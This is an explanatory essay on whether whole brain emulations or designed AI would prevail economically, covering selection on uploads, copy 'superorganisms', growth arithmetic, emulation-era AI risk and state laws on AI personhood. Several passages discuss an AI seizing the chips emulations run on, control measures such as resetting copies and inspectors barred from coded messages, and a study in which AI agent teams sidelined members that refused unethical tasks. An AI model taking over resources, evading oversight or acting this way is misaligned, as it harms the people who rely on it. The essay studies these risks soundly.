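In Bostrom's second scenario, the uploads keep their brains whole and selection acts through copying. The most profitable workers make the most copies, so the uploads best at earning and keeping hardware spread. Bostrom lists humor, love, games, art, dancing and parenting among the things that arguably give human life its meaning. People enjoy these because doing so helped their ancestors survive and have children, but it may not help uploads earn computing time. The fittest way of life might be "non-stop high-intensity drudgery", in which case uploads that never took time off would slowly replace those that did. Bostrom asks what grounds we have for being confident that this won't happen, though he doesn't predict that it will.

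Sotala compares the process to a 1967 experiment in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman put viral RNA in a dish with everything it needed to copy itself, then repeatedly moved the copies to fresh dishes. The fastest-copying RNA came to dominate, and after 74 generations it had shrunk from 4,500 bases to 220. But selection in the dish favored only fast copying. An emulation would have to pay for its hardware by doing difficult work for customers, so selection would keep whatever helps it do that work.

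This might include a lot of what we value. Beren Millidge argues in the talk *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026) that human values came out of harsh competition. Affection helps animals cooperate, play and curiosity help them explore, and anger makes cheating costly. Competition also doesn't have to make everything alike. Plankton compete about as harshly as any organism, in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single species has replaced all the others.

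Millidge names conditions for such values to evolve, including roughly equal power, repeated dealings and a memory for who cheated. Digital minds might not meet them. They would have less need for trust if they could read each other's code, and less need for rules against cheating if they could calculate exactly when it would benefit them. In the online discussion *when does competition lead to recognisable values*, one commenter objects that people tend to cooperate even when they don't benefit, and that this tendency collapses once fast, selfish copiers arrive. Millidge and the commenter could both be right, about different traits. Curiosity probably helps a researcher earn money, for example, but it is harder to see how playing the cello makes an accountant more useful to her employer.

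Uploads that worked all the time wouldn't necessarily be miserable. Bostrom (2014), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, warns readers against judging by how they would feel. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 18*, he points out, among other things, that employers would probably choose people who like work and that uploads wouldn't suffer injuries. *ems evolve* adds that nonstop work could be temporary. Once uploads had turned all the nearby matter into computers and sent probes to other stars, they would have nothing useful left to do and could spend everything on fun. But they would have to still want fun after a long period of selection against wanting it.

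### Why Bostrom wanted to control evolution

Bostrom's remedy is a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making body at the top that can control evolution. He reasons that smaller measures fail in the long run. An upload that refuses to give up its hobbies protects only its own, and a country that protects hobbies by law still shrinks relative to countries that don't. The decision-making body could be a suitable AI or the right group of uploads, as long as nobody could escape its rules.

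Sotala expects all such efforts to fail. Global agreements have a mixed record. As *ems evolve* points out, the world controlled CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer, but the results on carbon emissions, nuclear weapons and steroids in sport are less clear. Agreements work best when people agree on what they are protecting, can measure it and can catch cheats easily. Protecting a taste for music would be much harder than protecting the ozone layer, because inspectors would have to understand a mind's software well enough to tell whether it still liked music.

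Bostrom's argument also requires that the traits we value use resources that rivals without those traits can save. Minds can keep a trait without a world government if it produces at least as much as it uses, or if they have an income that competition can't reduce.

### Groups whose members accept deletion

Many emulations would object to being deleted. Shulman's superorganism is a group of emulations that don't object, so it can copy, test and delete its members freely.

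People's output varies a lot with tiredness, boredom and distraction. A superorganism would save each worker at its best moment, start a copy from that moment whenever a short task came up, and delete the copy when the task was done. Shulman thinks this might multiply productivity severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. For a longer job, the worker would first learn what the job required, and the superorganism would then save the trained version to copy. It could also try different teaching methods on thousands of copies, keep the best copies and delete the rest.

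Deletion would also keep the members loyal. Experience changes people, so copies that live long enough may develop aims of their own. A superorganism could thoroughly test one saved version, then replace each running copy with a fresh one before the running copy had time to change. Loyal copies could also protect the group's inventions. Customers who buy an improved worker have a strong incentive to pirate it, but loyal copies would refuse to multiply beyond the number that earned the group the most.

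Some people already hold views that would make deletion acceptable. If Parfit is right that psychological links matter more than identity, replacing an emulation with last night's copy is about as bad as forgetting a day. A soldier who would die for her country might do so a hundred million times if other copies carried on with her life. Even somebody who cares only about her own future copies has a reason to make them loyal to each other, because if she cares equally about two of them, she will want them to care equally about each other.

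A few such people would be enough. If wages barely cover the rent on the hardware, as Hanson forecasts, a group that gets more done per chip can pay a higher rent than emulations that insist on staying alive. A country could ban superorganisms, but it might soon fall behind one that allowed them.

War would also favor superorganisms. Shulman imagines a first strike that destroys the enemy but provokes a retaliation that kills 90% of the attacking side. Ordinary emulations on that side would each face a 90% chance of death, but a superorganism would lose copies it could replace. If its population doubled every month, replacing them would take a little over three months.

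Shulman sees this as a danger to human values. If even a small gain in productivity lets a group expand enormously, and a group that falls behind can't pay its rent, every group has to try changes that might drive its members mad or alter what they want. Over time, this could produce a population that earlier humans and emulations would have considered worthless. In space, the groups that spread fastest might be those that devote almost all their resources to expansion.

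But superorganisms could also provide the control over evolution that Bostrom wanted. A government could staff its police with copies of one trusted person and regularly reset them to the same saved state so that their views never drifted. Rival powers could inspect each other for treaty violations using joint teams of their own copies, then delete what the inspectors had learned. Shulman acknowledges that the same methods could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent dictatorship, and suggests choosing the first emulations very carefully.

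None of this gives emulations an advantage over designed AI. In a 2010 talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman applies the argument to any copyable software that could replace human workers. AI companies already start each task from the same saved network and end the session when the task is done. Even if a superorganism made emulations ten times as productive, they would still cost about a hundred times as much as AI at Binder's prices.

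### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered in October 2011 with *Shulman On Superorgs*. He observes that evolution and human organizations produce a lot of value sharing on small scales, such as a single brain or a team, but much less on large scales, such as a species or a nation. If large-scale value sharing were easy and very useful, he would expect to see more of it.

He mainly argues that people with identical values can still coordinate badly. They may know different things, misunderstand each other or do the same job twice. He also doubts that a mind's values sit in a small separate file that every copy could share. As copies adapt to different jobs, their values may change along with their skills, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of resources.

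Replacing copies before they change would avoid this, but the copies couldn't adapt to their jobs. Hanson argues that the group would innovate much less, because there may be no easy way to merge what different copies have learned into one mind. The copy that is best on average would also be worse at each job than a specialist.

Hanson thinks emulations could get most of the same gains from property, contracts and trade. An emulation could agree before copying itself that the copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay its rent. This would favor people who accept such deals peacefully but wouldn't require devotion to a group. Emulations would need property law anyway to protect them from other people's copies, so applying it among copies of one person would take little extra effort. He concedes that workers trained for the same job would often be copies of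 one emulation and would coordinate slightly better as a result.

Shulman's paper contains a partial answer, because a superorganism can save new versions after training and keep a different specialist for each job. But the more its specialists learn, the more their values may drift, so it still has to balance loyalty against skill. Contracts are also imperfect, because a copy with an hour left to run may regret what its original signed, and somebody then has to enforce the deal.

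Dwarkesh Patel makes an argument like Shulman's about AI firms in *What fully automated firms will look like*. Copies of one AI manager could oversee every project and share what they learn directly, so staff would no longer pursue their own aims. Human firms can't copy themselves, which limits how far selection can improve them, but AI firms could. But Patel doesn't think one firm would inevitably take over the economy, because a firm that plans everything internally can lose touch with what customers want, and profits and losses keep that in check.

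### What happens when AI models work with their own copies

AI models offer a rough test of how well copied minds cooperate, since copies of the same model start with the same values. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 32 puzzles to 11 models. Sometimes one copy saw the whole puzzle, and sometimes two copies each saw half and had to talk. Every model did worse when its copies had to cooperate, and the weakest lost about half of what they could do alone. The copies invented facts, failed to ask each other for missing information and accepted answers without checking them.

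This supports Hanson's claim that matching values don't guarantee good coordination. But the loss shrank as the models became more capable, and instructions aimed at the four most common mistakes recovered about 38% of it. Much more capable models might lose very little, so the objection could weaken in the long run.

Larger teams fail for similar reasons. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes an analysis of seven systems in which several AI agents share a job. These systems often did little better than a single agent. About 42% of the failures came from badly specified roles or tasks and 37% from misunderstandings between agents.

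A group may not even keep the values its members share. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave business problems to single models and to teams made from the same model. The teams did better on the business goals and worse on ethics. For Claude Opus 4.1, the teams' proposals scored 2.92 points lower on a seven-point ethics scale, or 2.27 points lower excluding cases where the AI refused the job.

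Agents with narrow tasks tended to overlook the ethical limits on the whole project. When some agents refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and finished without them. This was a kind of selection, and it changed the group's behavior without changing any member's values. The researchers chose problems in which ethics and profit conflict, so the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary work. But they suggest that Shulman's police force could behave badly even if every member were a copy of a decent person.

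### How differences in growth set shares

Selection doesn't need a large advantage. Suppose emulations start with 99% of all income and designed AI with 1%, and that designed AI's income doubles r times for each doubling of the emulations' income. After n emulation doublings,

emulations' share = 99 ÷ (99 + 2^((r − 1) × n))

The two shares are equal when 2^((r − 1) × n) reaches 99, which happens at n = 6.63 ÷ (r − 1).

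| AI doublings per emulation doubling | Emulation doublings until shares are equal | Until emulations have 1% | Time to equal shares, doubling monthly | Time to equal shares, doubling every 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 663 | 1,326 | 55 years | 9,900 years |
| 1.1 | 66 | 133 | 5.5 years | 990 years |
| 1.5 | 13 | 27 | 13 months | 200 years |
| 2 | 7 | 13 | 7 months | 100 years |

At r = 1.1, starting emulations at 99.9% instead of 99% would only delay equal shares from 66 doublings to 100. A starting share of 1% is more realistic, since designed AI is arriving first. Emulations would then fall to 0.1% after 33 doublings at r = 1.1, or after about three at r = 2.

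Small differences in spending could produce such gaps. For example, r is about 1.1 in a version of Bostrom's second scenario where both kinds of mind earn the same return on what they invest, but emulations spend 9% of their income on art and play while designed AI reinvests everything.

Bostrom (2009) gives a human example of the same arithmetic. The Hutterites, a religious community, kept growing even though many members left, because Hutterite women had nine children on average. He adds that such differences in birth rates would decide the future only if social and economic conditions stayed as they are.

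The calculation also shows when the world could safely wait before enforcing rules. *ems evolve* discusses whether people could leave rule-breaking emulations alone until they reach about 1% of the population. To grow from there to half, the rule-breakers would need another 66 doublings at r = 1.1, which leaves plenty of time, but only seven at r = 2. The blogger expects slightly altered emulations to be easy to deal with. It would be harder if uploading itself removed what we value, because emulations could multiply so much faster than biological humans.

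### What would break the calculation

The formula assumes that r is constant, but r would change if different kinds of mind filled separate niches. As designed AI became more common, extra copies would compete mainly with each other and earn less, while scarcer kinds of mind might earn more. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, and it helps explain why plankton are so diverse. If customers always spent 2% of the world's income on work that only human-derived minds could do, those minds' share would never fall below 2%.

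Trade could also link the two growth rates. If AI firms needed something that emulations supplied, demand for it would grow with the AI economy. Emulations that owned stock in AI firms would earn the same return as designed AI, and their share of wealth would fall only because they spent more of their income than designed AI did.

Energy limits economic growth. The world uses about 20 trillion watts, and the Sun gives off roughly 2^44 times as much. If a dollar of income always took the same amount of energy, the economy could double about 44 times before it used all the Sun's output. At r = 1.1, emulations that started with a 99% share would still have over 80% at that point.

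The blogger worries that very small disadvantages, such as having to store the instructions needed to value fun, could matter over enough cycles of reproduction. With an advantage of 0.1%, reaching equal shares would take about 6,600 doublings. The Sun's energy would support only about 44, and all the stars in the galaxy would add about 37 more. So growth alone couldn't make such a small disadvantage decisive unless minds became vastly more efficient with energy. But selection can continue after growth stops. Chips wear out, and if their replacements always go to the highest bidder, a mind that earns slightly more per watt will keep gaining share. Scarce energy or land protects the early arrivals only if they own it and don't have to sell.

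Enforced quotas on copying would also break the model, because a mind's growth would then depend on its permits instead of its productivity.

### Human in descent but not in character

In both Bostrom's scenario of drudges and Shulman's scenario of superorganisms, a large share of minds could be derived from humans. Many people today would still see nothing of themselves in a billion copies of one accountant that lacked her love of the cello or her fear of death.

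Hanson thinks people are too quick to reject such descendants. In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 18*, he compares them to children whose parents are considering disowning them, and notes that foragers often despised farming life, as farmers did industrial life. He advises people to look closely at what emulations would enjoy and take pride in before deciding whether to reject them. That is good advice, but it assumes that emulations would still enjoy something, so it wouldn't help with Bostrom's first scenario, in which there would be nobody to enjoy anything.

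Selection would leave minds that are human only by descent if the brain's basic structure remained economically useful but play and art did not. Designed AI makes that combination less likely to last, because an employer would save far more by renting an AI than by hiring an uploaded accountant who has lost interest in music. Bostrom's first scenario would not produce such minds either, since an upload made mostly of bought modules no longer counts as human-derived.

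Millidge's argument allows for the reverse, minds that are human in character but not in descent. If cooperation and exploration remain advantageous, designed AI might develop something like friendship and play without containing any part of a human brain. Someone who mainly wants friendship and play to continue might be content with that future, but someone who wants the accountant or her copies to be there to enjoy it would need a way to protect them from competition.

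## An emulated society that builds designed AI

Emulations could build some of the AI they compete with. If emulations arrived first, as Hanson assumed, their companies would have the same reason to develop designed AI as companies have now, since the owner of an AI that did a job for a thousandth of the price would become very rich. They would also run the same risk of building an AI that outthought them and pursued aims they hadn't chosen, and such an AI could take over the chips they run on. Uploading doesn't itself solve this alignment problem, because scanning an engineer teaches her nothing about how to give an AI the right aims.

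The share that emulations keep depends heavily on whether the AI they build serves them. A rival whose income grows a tenth faster would take dozens of income doublings to displace emulations, but an AI that seized the chips could cut their share to zero within days. If the AI served its emulated owners, they could keep a large income even if they weren't good at any job.

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Anna Salamon argues that a world of emulations is "not a stable state", because if human researchers can design AI, emulated ones can do it faster. So the era of emulations ends either when somebody builds AI or when the world permanently stops AI research.

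Designed AI is arriving first, so emulations would face this choice from the beginning only if something held AI back for decades. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI causes a series of disasters in the late 2030s, governments ban anything more advanced than a model called GPT-7, and by 2080 researchers see brain emulation as the best route to human-level AI. Even without a ban, a society that included emulations would face a version of the same choice whenever somebody proposed a more capable AI.

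### Two dangerous transitions

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asks whether the world would be safer if emulations came first. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 27*, he considers three supposed advantages and has doubts about all of them. Emulations might be easier to predict because we know how people behave, but we don't know how altered emulations would behave. They might also inherit human values, but copying someone's values may take a more exact model than copying their ability to work, and humans often aren't very nice. Finally, the transition might be slower, which would give people more time to respond, but would also make competition among many rival powers more likely, which Bostrom considers bad.

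He still thinks emulation would probably make the first transition safer than going straight to designed AI. But the world would then face a second transition, from emulations to AI, and he is unsure whether the two together would be safer than one.

Some made-up numbers show what this depends on. Suppose that going straight to designed AI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe (p), and that the transition to emulations carries a 10% risk (e). If the later transition to AI then carries a risk of q, the total risk is

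total risk = e + (1 − e) × q

With e at 10%, the total stays under 20% only if q is below about 11%. Emulations would have to cut the risk from AI almost in half just to make up for the danger of creating them. In general, going through emulations is safer only if

q < (p − e) ÷ (1 − e)

The table tries other values. All of them are illustrations, since nobody knows the real risks.

| Risk of AI alone | Risk of the emulation transition | Later AI risk must be below | Cut needed in AI risk |
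|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | impossible | impossible |
| 20% | 2% | 18.4% | 8% |
| 20% | 10% | 11.1% | 44% |
| 50% | 10% | 44.4% | 11% |
| 86% | 10% | 84.4% | 2% |

The last row uses a figure from a 2011 workshop of AI safety researchers. According to the online discussion *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, the workshop's report gave a roughly 14% chance of a good outcome if designed AI came first. For someone that pessimistic, an extra transition adds little to the total risk, because the world would probably be lost anyway. Bostrom similarly thinks that promoting emulation makes more sense if you doubt that humans can learn to control AI.

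The formula leaves out anything that goes wrong between the two transitions, such as a war among emulations or a permanent dictatorship. Those dangers would have to be included in e, and a longer era would have more of them.

### How much time faster thinkers would gain

Salamon's case for emulations includes a race between two powers. The United States was about four years ahead of the next country in building an atomic bomb. If a country with a similar lead had emulations running a thousand times faster than humans, it would have 4,000 years of thinking time to make its AI safe. Binder thinks today's chips allow emulations to run five times faster than humans, which would give the country 20 years. At Binder's prices, running a hundred emulated researchers for those four years would cost about $140 billion.

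She also argues that emulations would cope better than humans with progress in hardware. As chips improve, AI gets easier to build, even for people who don't understand it well. Emulations, unlike humans, would think faster on better chips, so they would get more thinking done for each improvement in hardware.

One commenter in the discussion of the 2011 workshop objects that emulation would give AI research more time as well as safety research, unless the people working on safety obtained most of the emulations. If both kinds of research speed up equally, the one that would have finished first will still finish first.

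Hardware can determine whether faster thinking lets emulations make designed AI safe before it arrives. Suppose that, at human speed, designing the AI takes 20 years of research and making it safe takes 40. The AI also needs new chips, which take ten years to develop however fast anyone thinks. At human speed, AI arrives 20 years before anyone can make it safe. At five times human speed, the AI research takes four years and the safety research takes eight, but the chips still take ten, so the safety research is finished two years before AI arrives. If good enough chips already exist, though, AI arrives after four years, while the safety research still takes eight.

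An emulated society would probably already have chips good enough for designed AI. Binder estimates that the chips that run one emulation could run over a thousand copies of a leading AI model. A world with enough hardware for a large population of emulations would therefore have far more than it needed for AI, and the first good AI program could spread across those chips very quickly.

The extra speed would help with only some of the work. Much of today's safety research consists of training models and seeing what they do. A three-month training run would seem to take 15 months to an emulation running at five times human speed, or 250 years at a thousand times. Fast emulations would gain most in areas like mathematics, where they don't have to wait for a machine.

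Another reason Bostrom gives to expect a milder second transition is that emulations would already be numerous and fast when AI appeared. An AI that thought a million times faster than a human would be only a thousand times faster than the typical emulation in Hanson's forecast. Bostrom thinks a smaller gap in ability probably makes AI easier to control. This seems right, but emulations would mainly narrow the gap in speed and numbers. An emulation that thinks a thousand times faster than a human may still be unable to understand a plan too complicated for any human.

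### Copied and tested researchers

Employers have to trust human researchers on fairly little evidence. Salamon points out that employers could test an emulated researcher repeatedly from the same saved state, then give copies narrow roles in which their behavior was predictable. A project might then have thousands of people who were very unlikely to steal an AI or let it out. She adds that moral objections might prevent this.

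Bradley and Saad illustrate those objections with the story of Emma, an emulation that a company builds by averaging the brain scans of thousands of volunteers and then adjusts by trial and error until she thinks coherently. Safety rules require the company to test her, so it secretly places her in virtual situations to see how she behaves. It also confines her, monitors her and changes her goals, which are all ordinary methods for making AI safe. Bradley and Saad describe ten kinds of wrong that such a process could easily involve, including deception, suffering and wrongful destruction. They conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating and aligning such minds until somebody solves these problems.

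An emulated society might take this more seriously than a human one, because its voters and judges would be emulations too. But if it banned secret tests and forced resets, the researchers would be less predictable, which would shrink the safety benefit.

In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, Binder doubts that the benefit is large. He argues that researchers can see much more of what happens inside a language model than inside a person, and that they will have put far more effort into testing it. A slightly inaccurate emulation might be "effectively drunk or insane", and even a perfect one might become untrustworthy in such strange circumstances. The point about visibility is a bit unfair, because engineers could record every neuron in an emulation. They wouldn't know how to interpret the recordings, but nobody can fully interpret a language model either. Humans also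 have a long record of caring about other humans, which AI lacks.

Emulations might also coordinate better than we do. Salamon mentions that copies of one person would have fewer conflicts, and that minds who could live for centuries may take fewer risks. Governments could prepare safety measures before emulations exist, because they know roughly what people are like. However, copies of one person would mostly improve cooperation within a project, while races happen between projects. Two countries that each employed copies of their most loyal citizen might trust each other even less than they do now.

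The races would also be faster. In today's economy, a company that stopped growing for six months to test its AI would fall about 2% behind a rival that grew with the economy. If the economy doubled every month, the rival would be 64 times as big by the end, so very few companies would pause voluntarily.

AI research would also need a smaller share of the economy's workers. On the earlier numbers, after five doublings an emulation economy could finish the remaining research within a month using less than one percent of its workers. A single large company might be able to run a project of that size, so a responsible majority could not keep AI safe just by being careful with its own systems.

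### Brain models that others turn into AI

Emulation research may also make designed AI more dangerous before any emulations exist. Some people want to speed up this research because AI seems close. Foresight Institute's *2024 Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024) brought researchers together in Berkeley partly to consider whether brain emulation could produce human-aligned software minds before unaligned AI arrives.

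Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* (2026), published on the EA Forum and LessWrong, argues that such efforts would probably backfire. Benson-Tilsen thinks a true emulation would be very good for humanity, but that nobody can build one without first building partial emulations, such as an accurate model of how a neuron learns or how a piece of cortex works. AI companies would have the skill and the motive to put those parts into AI. Benson-Tilsen expects most projects that make progress to stop after solving between 5% and 95% of the problems of emulation, and thinks any result in that range would be bad.

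Supporters of emulation sometimes propose using machine learning to fill gaps in the brain data. Benson-Tilsen replies that it is much easier to train a part that works than one that works the way a human's does. The result might resemble a person for thirty seconds and then slowly diverge, as its artificial learning rules changed it in ways no human would change. A project could leave out learning, but its emulations would then be about as useful as current language models. It could try to keep everything secret until the end, but that would be very hard for such a big project.

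To extend the earlier arithmetic, suppose an effort to speed up emulation has a one in ten chance of getting emulations first, and that emulations would then cut the later AI risk to 5%. Total risk in that case is 14.5% instead of 20%, so on average the effort lowers total risk by about half a percentage point. In the other nine cases, AI still comes first, and partial emulations may have made it arrive sooner or in a less safe form. If that raises the risk in those cases from 20% to more than about 20.6%, the effort does more harm than good. These numbers are also invented, but they show that a small increase in AI risk can cancel the benefit of an effort that is unlikely to succeed.

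The 2011 workshop reached a similar conclusion. It advised against speeding up emulation technology, mainly because doing so would, if anything, bring AI sooner and leave less time to prepare.

In a reply below Benson-Tilsen's article, Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain might inform AI safety, agrees that a project aiming at true human emulations would probably do harm. But he thinks people should judge each kind of brain research separately. His favorite example is connectomics, the mapping of neural connections.

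Byrnes's reasoning in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023) depends on a theory about two kinds of brain circuit. On this theory, the cortex and a few other areas run large, fairly uniform learning algorithms, while "steering" circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem determine what a person finds rewarding, including company and kindness. AI developers would like to copy the learning algorithms, but people who want AI to be kind need to understand the steering circuits.

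A wiring map of the cortex mostly records what one brain has learned rather than how it learns. The steering circuits are more like a collection of separate mechanisms, so a map of them would be very informative. Byrnes estimates that the steering system has a few thousand groups of neurons and that researchers carefully describe about ten more each year. At that rate, describing 3,000 groups would take about 300 years.

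Marblestone and Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, make a similar proposal. They point out that existing maps of cubic-millimeter pieces of cortex leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behavior. Without maps of those structures, they argue, safety researchers have to rely on cruder methods, such as training a model on people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

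Benson-Tilsen is skeptical of accepting slightly faster progress in AI in return for better safety research. Many people have made that trade, with bad results, so he thinks anyone proposing it again should face strong suspicion. Byrnes considers this an overreaction and says each proposal has to be judged on its actual argument. They suspect that they really disagree about whether to delay AI for as long as possible or try to solve alignment before it arrives. Byrnes doesn't believe anyone can delay AI forever, so he accepts a small risk of speeding it up.

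Byrnes's reply is a good defense of mapping the steering circuits, but it gives little support to emulation. An emulation also needs the cortex and its learning rules, which are the parts he would most like to leave unmapped.

Binder gives a different reason to worry less. He estimates that $100 million of emulation research would bring AI forward by only about a day on average, because neuroscience has contributed so little to AI. Benson-Tilsen agrees that it has contributed little, but thinks this is because neuroscience hasn't got very far. That could be true, and a project that came close to emulation would produce many more ideas than anything in Binder's average. But AI companies have made enormous progress without copying brains, so by the time anyone has a good partial emulation, they may have little left to learn from it. Future of Life Institute's *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous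 (with Steven Byrnes)* (2025) presents brain-inspired methods as perhaps the most plausible route to human-level AI, a view that looks weaker after another year and a half of progress in language models.

In a society that already had emulations, partial emulations would be much easier to make, because every emulation file contains a complete, working general intelligence. An engineer with a stolen copy could try to delete the memories and loyalties and keep the learning circuits. If the engineer understood the learning circuits better than the steering circuits, the result might be a very capable mind with no interest in anyone's welfare, which is the outcome Byrnes wants to avoid.

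### Would AI improve slowly enough to manage?

Hanson is less worried about the second transition because he doesn't expect a single AI to leap ahead. He and Yudkowsky debated this online in 2008, in an exchange later published as a book (Hanson and Yudkowsky), and again in person in 2011. The 2011 debate was about whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger part of their world than the first farmers or industrialists did. In *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, Hanson reports that the audience favored Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 after it. He adds that the result probably reflects little on him, since contrarians usually win such debates.

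If AI comes from many companies slowly adding tools, as Hanson expects, emulations would lose one kind of job at a time. They could watch each new system at work, fix its faults and write laws before the next one appeared. No AI would be so far ahead of the others that it could ignore the law.

So far, no AI has suddenly taken over, which fits Hanson's view, though progress has been much faster than he predicted. Progress that is slow relative to economic growth might still be quick for anyone who has to respond to it. In Hanson's scenario, regulators would have only ten months to respond while the economy doubled ten times.

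Gradual progress also helps only if people survive their mistakes and learn from them. Suppose designed AI arrives in ten generations, each with a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. If nobody learns from the failures, the total risk is 18%, almost as high as that of a single leap with a 20% risk. If people learn enough from each generation's failures to halve the risk of the next, the total is about 4%.

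Even perfectly gradual progress would not protect the human-derived share. Emulations could keep every AI under control and obey every law, and still lose nearly all their work to AI over a few dozen doublings.

### Choosing not to build it

An emulated society would need AI less than we do, because it could already copy its best workers. In the discussion of the 2011 workshop, one commenter argues that a group controlling all the emulations would have no strong reason to hurry to build AI, asking, "What does it buy them that they don't already have?" Such a group could spend centuries of its own time on the problem. Another commenter replies that "natural stupidity" might make the group hurry anyway.

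A ban on designed AI works only if one group is in charge. If many companies compete, each would compare the price of an emulation with the price of an AI. If the AI is roughly a thousand times cheaper, a company that secretly broke the ban could save about 99.9% of its wage bill.

Recent experience suggests that it is easier to call for restraint than to practice it. AI researchers, faith leaders, policymakers and national security staff have backed a Future of Life Institute statement against unsafe superintelligence, but development has continued. According to the newsletter *The Vatican, AI legal personhood, and Claude's constitution* (2026), Anthropic announced a revised safety policy in early 2026, which critics saw as a sign that competition had overridden principle. Holden Karnofsky, an employee who accepted much of the responsibility for the revision, has published his reasons. Binder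 gives only about a 1% chance that emulations would be useful for safety and that the world would also agree to a moratorium on AI.

To enforce a ban on designed AI, inspectors would have to know what every large computer was doing. In an emulated society, that would include the computers that run people's minds and homes. The 20,000 chips that run one emulation could run designed AI whenever the emulation paused, so inspectors would have to look inside those machines.

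A ban would also have to cover changes to emulations. In Bradley and Saad's story, emulation research stays legal because it doesn't use models that score above GPT-7, and the world ends up with a new kind of powerful AI that the people who wrote the ban hadn't considered. If emulations banned only AI built from scratch, somebody could start with an emulated brain and keep editing it until nothing human was left. So the law would need to limit how far anyone could alter a mind, including their own.

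Ideas are harder to control than chips. Byrnes notes that basic research that might make uranium enrichment cheap is still legal everywhere, and nobody has the job of checking it. The United States put export controls on an algorithm, but they didn't work, and a court found them unconstitutional. Benson-Tilsen thinks that treaties, professional norms and social stigma could still delay dangerous research considerably, though not forever.

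Emulations would have stronger tools for stopping AI research than we do. The police force of trusted copies that Shulman describes could have one officer for each civilian, and his treaty inspectors could be limited to short, public messages so that they couldn't pass on secrets in code. These measures might be enough, but policing would occupy half the population. Designed AI could do the inspecting with far fewer resources, but the society would then rely on the technology it was trying to avoid.

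The ban would also have to last. If it had a 1% chance of collapsing in each doubling of the economy, it would have about a 50% chance of surviving 69 doublings. That is over a thousand years at today's rate of growth, but less than six years if the economy doubles every month.

Emulations could instead allow AI that serves them and ban every other kind. They would need a reliable way to check an AI's aims before anyone used it, so they would have to solve much of the alignment problem first. They would still have to inspect other people's computers.

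But companies would have much less reason to cheat. If legal AI did 90% as much work per dollar as the most efficient illegal AI, a company that broke the law would get only about 11% more work for its money, instead of a thousand times more. Illegal AI could still spread if its owners reinvested the difference, but with such a small advantage it would have to double dozens of times to become common, so inspectors would have many chances to catch it.

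## Laws and property that could protect a human-derived share

Human-derived minds wouldn't need to win customers if they could live on what they own, as shareholders do. Retired people keep their houses even though younger people are more productive. The law could also give emulations rights that designed AI lacks, such as the right to own property, or limit how much designed AI anyone may make or run. Courts, banks and police would have to enforce these protections, and AI will probably do most of their work once it does most work in general.

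American state legislators have already begun to address legal status with chatbots, rivers and apes in mind, but some of what they wrote would also apply to emulations.

### State laws against AI personhood

A legal person doesn't have to be human. Liebman (2026) explains in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* that the dominant theory counts anything with legal rights or duties as a legal person, and that corporations, ships and cities already qualify. So a legislature could make emulations legal persons without settling whether they are conscious, but it could also deny them that status.

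In 2022, Idaho became the first state to rule out personhood for AI. Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) denies personhood to AI, animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects, but does not change the status of corporations or cities. Utah followed in 2024. Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) bars courts, agencies and the legislature from granting or recognizing legal personhood for eleven kinds of thing, including AI, land, weather and plants.

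Tennessee joined them in April 2026. According to FastDemocracy (2025), a site that tracks bills, "person" in the state's code now excludes AI, algorithms, software programs, computer hardware and any type of machine. The House passed the bill 93 to 2. The sponsors cited companies that appointed robots as chief executives and candidates who tried to run chatbots for office (Tennessee House Republicans, *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths*, 2026). Liebman points out that North Dakota's legislature removed the ban from its bill before passing it and kept only a general definition of "person", though some lists count the state.

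The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copy Utah's list, and that Oklahoma's House passed its own bill 94 to 2. The Oklahoma bill seems to have stalled, since HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) quotes its sponsor on bringing back some of his ideas in future. Supporters of the Idaho and Utah laws were mostly religious conservatives, but James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, describes a similar proposal from a Democrat, who also wants to stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability.

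### Would an emulation count as a person?

None of these laws mentions emulations, so a court would have to go by the wording.

| State | Status | Wording that matters | Would it cover an emulation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | law since 2022 | AI and inanimate objects, neither defined | probably |
| Utah | law since 2024 | AI, not defined, and inanimate objects | probably |
| Tennessee | law since April 2026 | any software program, hardware or machine | almost certainly |
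| Ohio | bill only | any software that can simulate humanlike thinking | yes |

In Utah, a lawyer for an emulation could argue that it isn't artificial intelligence, because the statute doesn't define the term and the emulation's intelligence came from a human brain. The other side would then argue that the emulation is an inanimate object because it runs on chips. The lawyer couldn't easily claim that the emulation is human, since the statute defines a human being as a member of the species *Homo sapiens*. But that definition matters only for the last item on the statute's list, which covers all other organisms, and software isn't an organism. A court could therefore recognize an emulation as a person without violating the statute if it accepted that the emulation was neither AI nor an object, but this isn't very likely.

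A court may strike down the statute. The Nonhuman Rights Project argues in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) that it is vague and unconstitutional, and the case was still pending in June 2026.

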